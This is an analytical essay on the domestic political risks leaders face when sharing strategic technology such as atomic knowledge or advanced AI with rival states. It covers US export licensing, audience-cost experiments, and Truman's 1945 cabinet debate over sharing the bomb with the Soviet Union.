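# Domestic Political Backlash Against Sharing Strategic Technology with Rival States

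## Kinds of technology sharing and who can punish a leader for it

Strategic technology is technology that could shift military or economic power between states, such as nuclear weapons, rockets or advanced AI. Governments usually guard it from rivals, but there are exceptions. Members of President Truman's cabinet proposed sharing atomic knowledge with the Soviet Union in 1945, and later presidents let American satellites fly on Chinese rockets and American firms sell AI chips to China. Sharing such technology, or proposing to, can cause a domestic backlash, in which voters, legislators, political opponents or the government's own officials turn against a leader for giving something valuable to an adversary.

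If two or more states pooled AI development, they would build advanced AI together, sharing some mix of chips, research, model weights and staff. This would be an unusually ambitious form of technology sharing, and a leader who agreed to it with a rival would have to expect a political fight at home. Historical cases and experiments on public opinion can help show how far the prospect of that fight limits what a leader can agree to.

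### What critics call a giveaway

Critics use "giveaway" for four acts: disclosing knowledge to a rival, selling it equipment, lifting a penalty on one of its firms, and working with it on a project. The acts differ in what the rival ends up with and in whether the government can later reverse them.

Disclosure is the hardest kind of sharing to undo, because the rival keeps what it has learned. In AI, this means sharing research findings, such as a better way to train a model or test whether it is safe. Scientists publish much of this anyway. The US *Code of Federal Regulations* (2023) exempts technology and software from the dual-use export rules if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. If a company or university decides to keep its results proprietary, they can fall under the rules again.

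Model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained AI model, have features of both knowledge and equipment. They are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without knowing how its developer trained it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, created controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes a ban on sending such weights to China and Russia, with an exemption for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

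The Trump administration disliked the rule, and in May 2025 Commerce told its staff not to enforce it. That August the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the administration also opposed controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). But Commerce did not formally repeal the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026. A company that sent closed weights to Beijing that month would therefore still have violated it.

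Selling equipment leaves the seller with more control. The buyer gets machines without necessarily learning how to make them, and the seller can stop deliveries and repairs. In AI, the equipment is mostly chips, especially those from the American company Nvidia. Companies can also use these chips without taking delivery of them. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes Chinese AI companies trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing outside China.

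The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and people that it believes threaten US security or foreign policy interests, and being listed can cut a firm off from American suppliers. Taking a Chinese AI developer or chipmaker off the list wouldn't itself transfer technology, but it would let the company buy more freely. Some critics see little difference between lifting a penalty and declining to impose one. In November 2026, Reuters reported that a growing number of lawmakers were attacking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, partly because the administration had refused to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies.

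A joint project can combine all of these. In a shared AI laboratory, American and Chinese staff would train the same models on the same chips, read each other's code, and learn each other's unwritten working habits. The United States and China have no such laboratory, but existing rules suggest what legal obstacles one would face. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) explains that releasing controlled know-how or source code to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Sharing such material with a Chinese researcher in California may therefore require a licence, just as sending it to a buyer in Shenzhen would.

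The exemption for published research would cover results that the partners in such a laboratory mean to publish, but not controlled technology that one of them brings in to do the work. The laboratory could also lose the exemption for a dangerous result if it withheld that result for safety reasons.

### How the United States licenses exports

An export licence is government permission to sell or send controlled items or knowledge abroad. The U.S. Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of that power to the executive branch. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department licenses exports of weapons and other items on the Munitions List. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The exporter has to work out which department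 controls its product.

A company that wants to sell a controlled chip applies to BIS. Within nine days, BIS must act on the application or refer it to other departments, normally Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee, whom the Commerce Secretary selects, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The panel and the board decide by majority vote. The departments have 90 days for the whole process, but the president has no deadline.

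Few disputes have reached the cabinet-level board. In the late 1990s the committee's chair said that nobody had appealed to the board since 1988, according to *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, a chapter of the House Select Committee's Cox Report.

State runs a stricter system. The Cox Report chapter and GAO's *Defense Trade* (2005) describe the main differences as they stood at the time:

| | Commerce | State |
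|---|---|---|
| What officials weigh | Economic, security and foreign policy interests | Security and foreign policy first |
| Who can block a licence | No single department | Defense on security grounds, State on foreign policy grounds |
| If foreign firms sell the same item | Can be a reason to lift the control | Makes no difference |
| Exports to China | Possible | Mostly prohibited |
| Oversight by Congress | Lighter | Quarterly reports and advance notice of large sales |

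These differences make the two departments likely to decide the same case differently. Refusing a sale to a rival protects the interests that State puts first, while Commerce has to weigh the security benefit against the business an American exporter would lose. The Reagan administration moved licensing out of Commerce's trade-promotion office in 1985 but kept both jobs in the department. In *Export Controls* (2025), GAO reported that officials from other departments still complained that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

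Dual-use goods cause most of the disputes. The United States prohibits most arms exports to China, so there is little debate about pure weapons. Both sides have reasonable arguments about dual-use goods, because the same chip can train a medical model or a military one, and the buyer decides which after delivery. A large civilian market also gives sellers a strong reason to lobby.

Departments can also fight over which list an item belongs on, since the list often decides the outcome. Commerce and State disagreed for years over items related to missiles and night vision. GAO found in an earlier report, also called *Export Controls* (2002), that over 30 decisions on space-related items stalled during one such dispute, while companies exported their products under differing controls. Presidents moved commercial satellites from State to Commerce in 1992 and 1996, and Congress moved them back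 in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999. Commerce could also rule that an item needed no licence, in which case other departments might never see it. In 1997 it referred only 22 of 3,374 classification requests to State.

### Who can punish a leader

Voters can withdraw their approval of a leader and then their votes. An audience cost is the support a leader loses for breaking a public commitment. A concession cost is the support a leader loses for giving a rival something of value, whether or not that breaks a promise. A second-term US president cannot run again, so any punishment at the polls falls on the president's party.

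Legislators have more tools, including hearings, subpoenas and new laws. Members of the opposing party have a motive to use them, or to criticize the leader publicly if they lack the votes. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats held a news conference during President Trump's September 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping to press him over his dealings with Xi. A president can usually dismiss criticism from the other party as routine, but it is harder to dismiss members of the president's own party when they chair the committees.

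Officials can punish a leader by talking to the press. Export licensing gives them a lot to disclose, because several departments may see a sensitive application and those that opposed it know exactly what was approved. Firms that gain from a sale will defend it, while those that lose may supply critics with money and technical arguments.

Most of these groups were active in November 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent opponent of export controls, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, an executive at one of Nvidia's customers whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. In *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, Mollenkamp (2026) reported that the Republican leader in the Senate backed an investigation and that his Democratic counterpart asked what Trump had known when he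 invited Huang aboard Air Force One. The Republican chair of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party threatened a subpoena. Two insiders familiar with the matter also told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out.

A scandal can damage a leader's approval, an ally's job, a firm's business or the policy itself without damaging the other three. Huang lost his job only briefly and was back by 29 November, after Trump had vouched for him (Nash, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, 2026). Two House committees interviewed him on 1 December, and he was due before the Senate Banking Committee two days later (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). At least four bills threatened the policy, as did a proposed amendment to the annual defense authorization act that would ban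 exports of certain very powerful chips to "countries of concern". None of this removed Trump from office or stopped him from governing, although a new law would narrow his choices.

Most voters do not follow export licensing, but legislators still have reason to pay attention to it. Blocking a harmless deal carries almost no political risk, because few people will notice a sale that never took place, but a member who defends a deal that later helps a rival's army gives opponents material for a campaign advertisement. Legislators therefore respond to what voters would think if someone told them about a deal. They do not have to watch every licence themselves, because they can wait for journalists, firms or disgruntled officials to report problems, which political scientists call "fire alarm" oversight. The defense bill then gives them a convenient way to act, since Congress passes it every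 year and members can attach other measures to it.

The Nvidia affair fits this account fairly well. Congressional leaders called for investigations nine days after the midterm elections, when the next congressional elections were almost two years away. But a suspected spy and a famous executive would draw attention in any year, so the episode is weaker evidence of how Congress would treat a dull technical agreement. When nothing raises an alarm, inattention probably protects a leader more often than it hurts.

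### Deals that never happen and successes nobody notices

It is hard to measure how much the threat of domestic punishment constrains leaders, partly because they avoid the deals they expect to be punished for, and those deals never enter the historical record.

Counting only the deals that leaders made can greatly understate the risk of punishment, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose leaders could make 100 deals with rivals, of which 80 would each carry a 90% chance of punishment and 20 a 10% chance. Leaders who can tell the difference make only the 20 safer deals, and on average two of those lead to punishment. A historian who counts the cases finds a punishment rate of 10%, although the rate across all 100 would have been 74%. If punishment were certain and leaders always avoided it, the historian would find no punished leaders.

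Archives help somewhat, because they hold proposals that a cabinet discussed and dropped, and drafts that negotiators narrowed before anyone outside saw them. But officials who abandon an idea tend to say that Congress would never have accepted it, which may be the real reason or an excuse. Archives also have no record of ideas that everyone thought too dangerous to raise.

The other problem biases the evidence in the opposite direction, because scandals lead to hearings, reports and books, while sharing that goes smoothly is recorded in licensing files. Commerce received 11,472 licence applications in fiscal year 1997. Its interagency committee handled 634 disputed cases that year, and only about 5% of the cases it reviewed went up to the next level. In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 applications to release controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, roughly 580 of them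 concerning Chinese citizens, and almost none of the decisions from either year became widely known.

Nobody knows the size of either distortion, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The quiet cases are also a poor guide to pooling AI development. Most were small, many of the 1997 applications had nothing to do with a rival, and nearly all were company requests decided by a civil servant. A shared AI laboratory, by contrast, would need a president to propose it in public and defend it for years.

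## Audience costs: the theory and the experiments

Research on how voters punish leaders over foreign policy grew out of a puzzle about military threats. A leader who is bluffing will make the same threat as one who means to fight, so a rival has little reason to believe either. Yet governments sometimes give way to threats. The political scientist James Fearon proposed that the prospect of punishment at home makes some threats believable, and most later work on audience costs starts from his argument.

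### How punishment at home makes a threat believable

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which two leaders keep escalating until one of them attacks or gives way. Giving way brings an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Escalating is therefore risky for a leader who expects to retreat, so continuing to escalate shows the rival that retreat is unlikely. The rising cost can also trap a leader who would have given way in the first week, because by the third week backing down may be worse than war. A rival who sees this has good reason to concede, but if both leaders reach that point before either concedes, they fight.

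Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford, reduced the argument to a few moves in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (2009). Leader A wants a prize, worth 1, that Leader B holds. If A makes a threat, B can hand over the prize or resist. If B resists, A must fight or back down, and backing down brings a domestic reaction that Tomz calls d.

Suppose that war would be worth −0.3 to each side. If voters don't mind an empty threat, d is 0 and A would rather back down than fight. B can work this out, so it resists. If voters mind a great deal and d is −0.5, A would rather fight. B then gives up the prize, because doing so leaves it with 0 and a war would leave it with −0.3. A gains from having voters who would punish a retreat, and they don't have to punish one because B gives in.

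Fearon distinguished the audience cost from the loss involved in conceding the disputed issue itself. Snyder and Borghard (2011) point out in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that a leader suffers this loss no matter when the concession comes or how far the crisis has escalated. The domestic part of the loss is the concession cost.

### Experiments on threats and promises

Leaders avoid bluffs that voters would punish, just as they avoid risky deals, so the historical record is a poor guide to how voters would react. Tomz avoided this problem by using survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). In one experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Half read that the president stayed out, and the other half read that the president threatened to intervene and then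 did nothing. The invader won in both versions, so any difference in opinion had to come from the empty threat.

About 33% of respondents disapproved of the president who stayed out, and 49% disapproved of the one who made an empty threat. Tomz's estimate of the audience cost is the difference, 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22 points. In other experiments, the cost was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating.

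A sixteen-point loss of approval is, by itself, weak evidence of what a president would do, because the alternative to backing down is fighting, which voters may like even less. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, therefore measured approval at every possible end to a crisis, including war. Similarly, a president who loses support by sharing technology might also have lost some by refusing, for example if refusal led to a trade war.

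Politicians seem to expect audience costs. In the summer of 2006, Tomz and three students put nearly the same story to 47 British members of parliament. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. With so few MPs, the true difference could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points. But these expectations matter a lot for deals that never happen, because a leader who drops a proposal is acting on a guess about voters and never finds out whether it was right.

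Comparing an empty threat to staying out can mix two objections. Some respondents may dislike the retreat, while others dislike the threat because they never wanted the president to get involved. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate an inconsistency cost, for saying one thing and doing another, from a belligerence cost, for threatening force at all. They concluded that the usual design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two costs varies considerably with the leader's constituency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) makes a similar criticism of the stories used in earlier surveys and considers a further explanation, that voters see the president as incompetent.

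A leader who shares technology is more likely to be breaking a promise of restraint than backing down from a threat. In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested reactions to both kinds of reversal among 2,226 Americans recruited in 2014 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Some respondents read that the president had promised to stay out of a conflict and then sent troops. In some versions where the president changed course, the story added that new information had shown the change to be in the national interest and that military experts agreed.

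| What the president said | What the president did | Approval with no reason given | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| "We will intervene" | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| "We will intervene" | Intervened | 53% | – |
| "We will stay out" | Intervened | 41% | 51% |

Breaking the threat lowered the president's popularity by 22 points, and breaking the promise lowered it by 12. Citing new information removed nearly all of the penalty for the broken promise. It more than removed the penalty for the broken threat, leaving the president who backed out 14 points more popular than the one who had stayed out all along. A president who had promised to keep a technology from China could try the same defence, by arguing that the technology was now less sensitive or the danger of not cooperating greater. But this defence was easier to make in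 the experiment, where respondents read that the experts agreed, than it would be in a real dispute over AI, where the president's opponents would have experts of their own.

### From broken threats to concessions

The presidents in these stories broke their word, but they gave the rival nothing that belonged to the United States. Sharing technology means handing over something American, so experiments on compromise are a closer match.

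In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager asked Americans about a dispute in which the United States and Russia both claim a resource-rich part of the Arctic. Approval of the president depended on whether the division of the territory looked fair. Voters who think this way might accept a technology transfer as part of an even exchange but reject the same transfer as a gift. A fair split of territory is relatively easy to recognize, but few voters could judge whether an American training method is worth as much as a Chinese one, so critics could easily call the exchange lopsided.

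Who makes the offer also seems to matter. Ryan Brutger, in *The Power of Compromise* (2021), ran experiments on security and economic disputes and found that leaders could reduce or avoid the loss of approval by proposing a compromise themselves. Liberals were more willing than conservatives to support compromise, which in the United States gave Republican presidents more room to make one. On this evidence, a president would do better to propose a joint AI project to Beijing than to accept an identical Chinese proposal.

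### Why hawks can concede more than doves

A hawk is a leader known for favouring force and firmness towards rivals, and a dove is one known for favouring conciliation. Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, visited China in 1972 and gained from it politically, which gave rise to the saying that only Nixon could go to China. The usual explanation is that voters know less than the president about the state of the world, so they use the president's reputation to judge a deal. When a dove proposes one, voters cannot tell whether it is good or the president just likes deals. They have more reason to trust a hawk who proposes one, because hawks normally prefer confrontation.

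In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the saying with survey experiments and found that hawks have an advantage. Mattes and Weeks (2018) described one of the experiments in an article for general readers. In spring 2017, a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 during a tense rivalry with China. The researchers randomly assigned Richards a party and a reputation as a hawk or a dove. In half of the stories, Richards withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and in the other half he kept things as they were.

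Conciliation raised disapproval of both kinds of president, by 35 points for a dove and 12 points for a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, and the dove lost more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk ended up more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove was still less popular.

This is probably the closest of these experiments to technology sharing, because the president gives a rival something of military value without having broken any promise. Two differences suggest that sharing AI would provoke more backlash. A president can send troops back to the Arctic but cannot take back what China has learned. China's friendly response was also easy to see, whereas the main benefit of a joint safety project might be preventing an accident, and the president would get no credit for that.

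Voters may also admire hawks for reasons unrelated to any particular deal. Friedman (2022), in *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, used American election surveys and an experiment to show that voters associate hawkish positions with strong leadership. Hawks benefited from seeming strong, whether or not voters found them more decent or compassionate. A candidate might therefore try to look strong by opposing a deal that most voters mildly favour.

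Legislators have the same difficulty as voters in judging a president's motives, but they can demand something in return for their support. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), a study of the Senate's approval of arms control treaties, Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that doves can get treaties approved but have to make larger concessions to hawkish senators, usually on other issues. Barack Obama won approval of the New START nuclear treaty in 2010 after his administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. A dove's deal may therefore raise defence spending without lowering the president's approval rating.

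A hawkish reputation can help a leader at home but make the public in a rival country less willing to reciprocate a concession. In 2021 Mattes and Weeks ran two more experiments, with a total of over 4,500 respondents, in which a Russian president closed military bases in the Arctic and Americans said whether the United States should close some of its own. When the United States was the stronger power there and Russia closed one base, about 30% wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk and about 46% if he was a dove. Respondents were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did.

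When Russia was stronger and closed only one of its nine bases, reputation made almost no difference, and fewer than one in five Americans wanted to reciprocate. Support rose to 44% when Russia closed seven of the nine, which left the United States ahead. Americans were unwilling to make concessions that would leave their country behind, however sincere the other leader seemed. If they think about AI in the same way, a president would find it easier to share technology when the United States has a clear lead than when the race is close.

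Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, is more optimistic about hawks as negotiating partners. In this account, foreign governments like to deal with an elected hawk, who can deliver support at home, and with an unelected dove, who is keen to negotiate and has no voters to convince. Goldfien's two cases fit this pattern: Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev ending the Cold War, and Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat making peace between Israel and Egypt. Ordinary citizens may distrust a foreign leader's hawkish reputation while their government, which knows more about that leader's domestic position, values it. But Goldfien chose the cases partly because scholars had already studied them, and both are successes, so they show that the pairing can work but not how often it does.

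### The evidence from real crises

Historians and political scientists who have looked for audience costs in real crises have mostly failed to find them. Snyder and Borghard reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened autocracies, and closely studied those where audience costs should have been easiest to see. They found no clear case of a public that opposed military action and then punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat.

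The Suez crisis of 1956 is their best example. Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to withdraw from the Suez Canal and let their troops in. When President Nasser refused, they bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but pulled out after the United States threatened to cut off financial help to Britain. The threat was clear and the retreat was public, yet a few days later 53% of Britons agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, easily won a vote of confidence.

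The Iran hostage crisis hurt President Carter politically, but Snyder and Borghard attribute the damage to his policy rather than to a broken threat. In January 1980, three months before Carter threatened military action to free the hostages, 58% of Americans already thought he should have done more. On this reading, voters care much more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what the leader said. Marc Trachtenberg, in *Audience Costs* (2012), examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence of audience costs in them.

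The sceptics' historical evidence against audience costs is compatible with large concession costs. If voters care mainly about substance, a leader who wants to share technology gets little protection from having avoided any promise on the subject. The British public forgave Eden because he retreated towards the policy it preferred. A president who gives AI technology to a rival that most voters distrust would be moving away from what those voters want.

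Snyder and Borghard also doubt that survey results carry over to real politics, because a survey tells every respondent about the broken threat, while news coverage may barely mention it. The same doubt applies to experiments on concessions. All 1,200 respondents in the 2017 experiment learned what President Richards had done, but few real voters would hear about an export licence. The experiments may still understate the damage from a deal that becomes well known, since nobody in the scenario attacks the president for it.

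*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) estimates audience costs for 125 countries from historical evidence. It uses a mathematical model of repeated disputes to find the audience costs that best explain the disputes countries actually had. In the model, raising a country's audience costs makes it start more disputes, because it can expect its opponents to back down. A country will accept a large audience cost today only if it expects a lasting peace afterwards.

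Their method deals with the problem that leaders avoid situations in which voters would punish them, because it treats the avoidance as evidence, but it depends more heavily on the model. A government may refuse to back down for fear of looking weak to other governments, and a pattern of disputes does not easily distinguish that fear from a fear of voters. Snyder and Borghard can trace what people said and thought in a crisis, but they cannot observe the crises that leaders avoided.

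### A simple model of the decision to share

In a simple illustrative model, a leader considering sharing technology with a rival expects a gain, B. Sharing has a probability, q, of setting off a backlash that would do the leader harm of size C. The leader shares if B is greater than q times C. With invented values of B = 10 and C = 40, the leader shares only if q is below 0.25.

Changing C shows how much the threshold depends on who the leader is and what the leader has promised:

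| Leader | Gain (B) | Cost of a backlash (C) | Shares only if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove who has made no promise | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Dove who promised never to share | 10 | 60 | 0.17 |
| Dove who will not face voters again | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Hawk who has made no promise | 10 | 14 | 0.71 |

The hawk's cost of 14 is the dove's 40 scaled by the ratio that Mattes and Weeks found, 12 points to 35, and rounded. This assumes that political damage rises in proportion to disapproval, which is only a guess. Losing five points might ruin a president with a narrow majority but do little harm to a very popular one.

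A leader can also make concessions to reduce the chance of a backlash. If q is 0.4, the dove in the first row expects to lose 16 from a backlash and gain 10 from the deal, and so abandons it. If concessions to hawkish legislators lower the dove's payoff by 3 but reduce q to 0.1, the expected loss from a backlash falls to 4 and the deal is worth 3 overall. This is the logic of the ratification premium. Legislators can also demand more concessions for their support, up to the point where the deal is no longer worth having.

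Unlike a one-time sale, a joint AI laboratory would give critics something to attack every year. If the chance of a damaging backlash is 5% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one is 23% over five years and 26% over six. A leader with a threshold of 25% would accept the five-year project and refuse the six-year one, unless the extra year brought a larger gain. In practice, the yearly risk would probably change. It might fall as people got used to the laboratory, or jump after a spy scandal.

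B is the gain to the leader, which may be much smaller than the gain to the country. Cooperation that prevents a disaster in twenty years could be worth a great deal to the public and almost nothing to a president who leaves office in two. The leader also has to guess q, and an overestimate is hard to correct. If the true chance is 0.15 and advisers put it at 0.3, the dove turns down a deal worth making and doesn't find out that the estimate was wrong.

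### Designing an experiment on technology sharing

An experiment could replace the Arctic bases in the 2017 design with a technology, and compare a president who shares it with one who does not. To be useful for judging an AI agreement, it would have to vary several features of the story at random:

- what the president shares, such as safety research, chips or the weights of a leading model
- what the rival gives in return
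- whether the United States is clearly ahead or only level
- whether the president is a hawk or a dove, and had promised not to share
- whether the president announces the deal or a newspaper reveals it
- whether members of the president's own party attack it

The last two would make the experiment more like a typical export controversy. The researchers would also need a large sample. With 2,000 respondents, they could measure the effect of one two-way feature, such as whether the president had made a promise, to within about 4 points. Testing whether a promise hurts doves more than hawks would require comparing four groups, which would raise the margin of error to about 9 points, enough to hide a politically important difference.

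Even a very good experiment of this kind would estimate only C, the damage once voters know about the deal, and not q, which depends on whether an official leaks, a rival firm complains or a committee chair decides to hold hearings. Evidence on q has to come from cases where leaders shared strategic technology or tried to.

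## Sharing atomic knowledge, 1945–1946: Truman's cabinet and the McMahon Act

In September 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was still formally its ally. Some of President Truman's most senior officials wanted to offer Moscow a share of atomic knowledge and a joint say over the weapon, but Truman never made the offer. Within a year Congress had passed the McMahon Act, which was so strict that it also denied atomic knowledge to Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb.

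### Stimson's proposal

The offer was the idea of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, who had overseen the bomb project. In July 1945 he had advised Truman to go slowly on sharing until the Soviet Union gave its citizens more freedom. By September he had decided that the United States could not use the bomb to bring about such a change and that demanding it would only cause resentment. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, set out a new plan (Stimson, 1945).

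Stimson argued that because Britain was already a partner in the bomb, shutting the Soviets out would look to them like an Anglo-American bloc and lead them to start a secret arms race. He expected them to build a bomb within four to twenty years whatever the United States did, so secrecy could only delay them. He cared less about when they got the bomb than about whether they would cooperate once they had it. He admitted that an early approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might give Moscow the bomb a little sooner, but he thought the danger of permanently embittering relations was greater.

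Under Stimson's plan, the United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one unless all of them agreed. The three might later exchange what they learned about commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy. Stimson's most emphatic advice was that the United States should approach Moscow directly, after talking to the British, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a conference full of small nations.

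Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson that month, endorsed the plan and stressed that it did not include handing over instructions for building a bomb (Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*). But Stimson also left out any method of checking that the other side had stopped work, and opponents soon noticed the omission.

### The cabinet meeting and the leak

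Truman asked Stimson to present his ideas to the cabinet on 21 September, which was Stimson's 78th birthday and his last day in office. The minutes, in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), give a line or two to each of the 18 people who spoke besides the president. Half of them were broadly on Stimson's side:

| Position | Speakers |
|---|---|
| For Stimson's approach | Stimson and Patterson (War), Acheson (State), Wallace (Commerce), Schwellenbach (Labor), Hannegan (Post Office), and the agency heads Fleming, McNutt and Blandford |
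| Against | Vinson (Treasury), Clark (Attorney General), Anderson (Agriculture), Forrestal (Navy) |
| For waiting | Krug and Snyder, who ran wartime economic agencies, and Senator McKellar |
| Raised related points | Fortas (Interior), Crowley (Foreign Economic Administration) |

The first two groups are less distinct than they look in a table. Hannegan said only that he respected Stimson's judgment, and Krug agreed with Stimson but wanted six months to cool off. Forrestal promised a written opinion. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace, 1996) describes him as the plan's fiercest opponent, who considered the bomb "the property of the American people" and doubted that anyone could trust the Soviets.

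Much of the argument was about something Stimson had not proposed. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, said that if the government was willing to give away this information, it should consistently give away all its other military devices too, and asked whether the United States would get anything back. Truman interrupted to say they were discussing an exchange of scientific, not industrial, knowledge. Acheson, who was running the State Department while Secretary James Byrnes was in London, later called the discussion "unworthy of the subject".

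The day after the meeting, the *New York Times* reported that the cabinet had considered a proposal by Henry Wallace to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret*. The plan was Stimson's, and the report also misstated what it contained. In the minutes, Wallace speaks ninth and says that science cannot be restrained and that the country had to choose between bitterness and peace. The minutes are terse, so he may have said a good deal more.

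The mistake mattered because Stimson was an elderly Republican who had just helped win the war, while Wallace was the cabinet's best-known dove. If voters and legislators judge a deal by a leader's reputation, as the experiments on hawks and doves suggest, then attaching Wallace's name to the plan made it harder to defend before anyone had read it.

Two senior senators from Truman's own party opposed sharing the bomb. Tom Connally, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called for complete secrecy about it. Kenneth McKellar, the Senate's president pro tempore, had sat in on the cabinet meeting. He wrote to Truman on 27 September that giving other nations the formula "without money and without price" would invite them to prepare for another world war (McKellar, 1945).

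Acheson's written advice reached the White House four days after the meeting. He supported a direct approach to Moscow but added that talks need not involve disclosing much more than the world already knew. He also wanted Truman to explain the aim to Congress first. Chace has no doubt that Acheson was reacting to the uproar. The timing fits, but Truman had already ruled out sharing industrial knowledge at the meeting, so Acheson may have been responding to the president's position as much as to the press.

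### What the public thought

Most Americans opposed giving up the secret of the atomic bomb. In October 1945, Gallup asked whether the United States should keep the secret or put it under the control of the new United Nations Security Council. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) reports that 71% wanted to keep it and 17% chose the Security Council, almost the same as in September.

Only 22% of Americans told Gallup that the United States could keep the secret of the bomb, and 65% thought other nations would develop bombs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 36% wanted to guard a secret that they expected to lose, perhaps because a head start of a few years was still worth having. Many people had therefore already accepted Stimson's main argument, that the secret could not be kept for long, and still wanted to guard it.

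Support for international control was much higher when pollsters asked about preventing the bomb's use and did not mention a secret. The National Opinion Research Center asked whether the country should defend itself mainly by making better bombs than anyone else or by relying on a world organisation to stop all countries, including the United States, from using them. Respondents preferred the world organisation by 48% to 43%. Asked how such an organisation could best succeed, 54% chose a kind of world government that could ban atomic bombs everywhere and send detectives into every country, including their own.

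Gallup found that 60% of Americans opposed lending Russia six billion dollars, and 60% also opposed a smaller loan to Britain. So the polls on the atomic secret measured hostility to giveaways in general as well as distrust of Moscow.

There is no sign that the episode hurt Truman, though it helped that he had not shared anything. Gallup figures published on 1 November put his approval at 82%, down from 87% in July. Later in November, *Fortune* published a survey on what people disliked about his record. It had separate entries for his unemployment bill and for a plane he had given to the French leader Charles de Gaulle, but none for the bomb. Only 2% of Americans named controlling the bomb as the country's most important problem, against 42% who named jobs.

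### From the October statements to the Moscow conference

Truman's message to Congress on 3 October combined arguments from both sides. He warned of a desperate arms race and proposed talks on international control, first with Britain and Canada and then with other nations. He also said that the theory behind the bomb was already widely known. Time's *International* argued that this changed the whole debate, because it was pointless to argue about sharing a secret that would soon be out. But it also described public opinion as "stridently" against giving up the American lead in production.

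Five days later, Truman was blunter with reporters at Reelfoot Lake in Tennessee. He said that the real secret was the engineering know-how and that he would not share it. If the Soviets caught up, they would have to do it "on their own hook, just as we did".

Truman's Secretary of State, Byrnes, opposed even the talks. On 10 October he told the secretaries of war and the navy that he had begged Stimson not to recommend international consultation, and that he would plead with Truman not to press it. He first wanted to see whether the wartime allies could agree on a decent peace. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) also record Forrestal's warning that domestic pressure for international control was growing, and Byrnes's agreement. The two officials most opposed to Stimson's plan were therefore worried, at least that month, that the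 public would push Truman towards an agreement.

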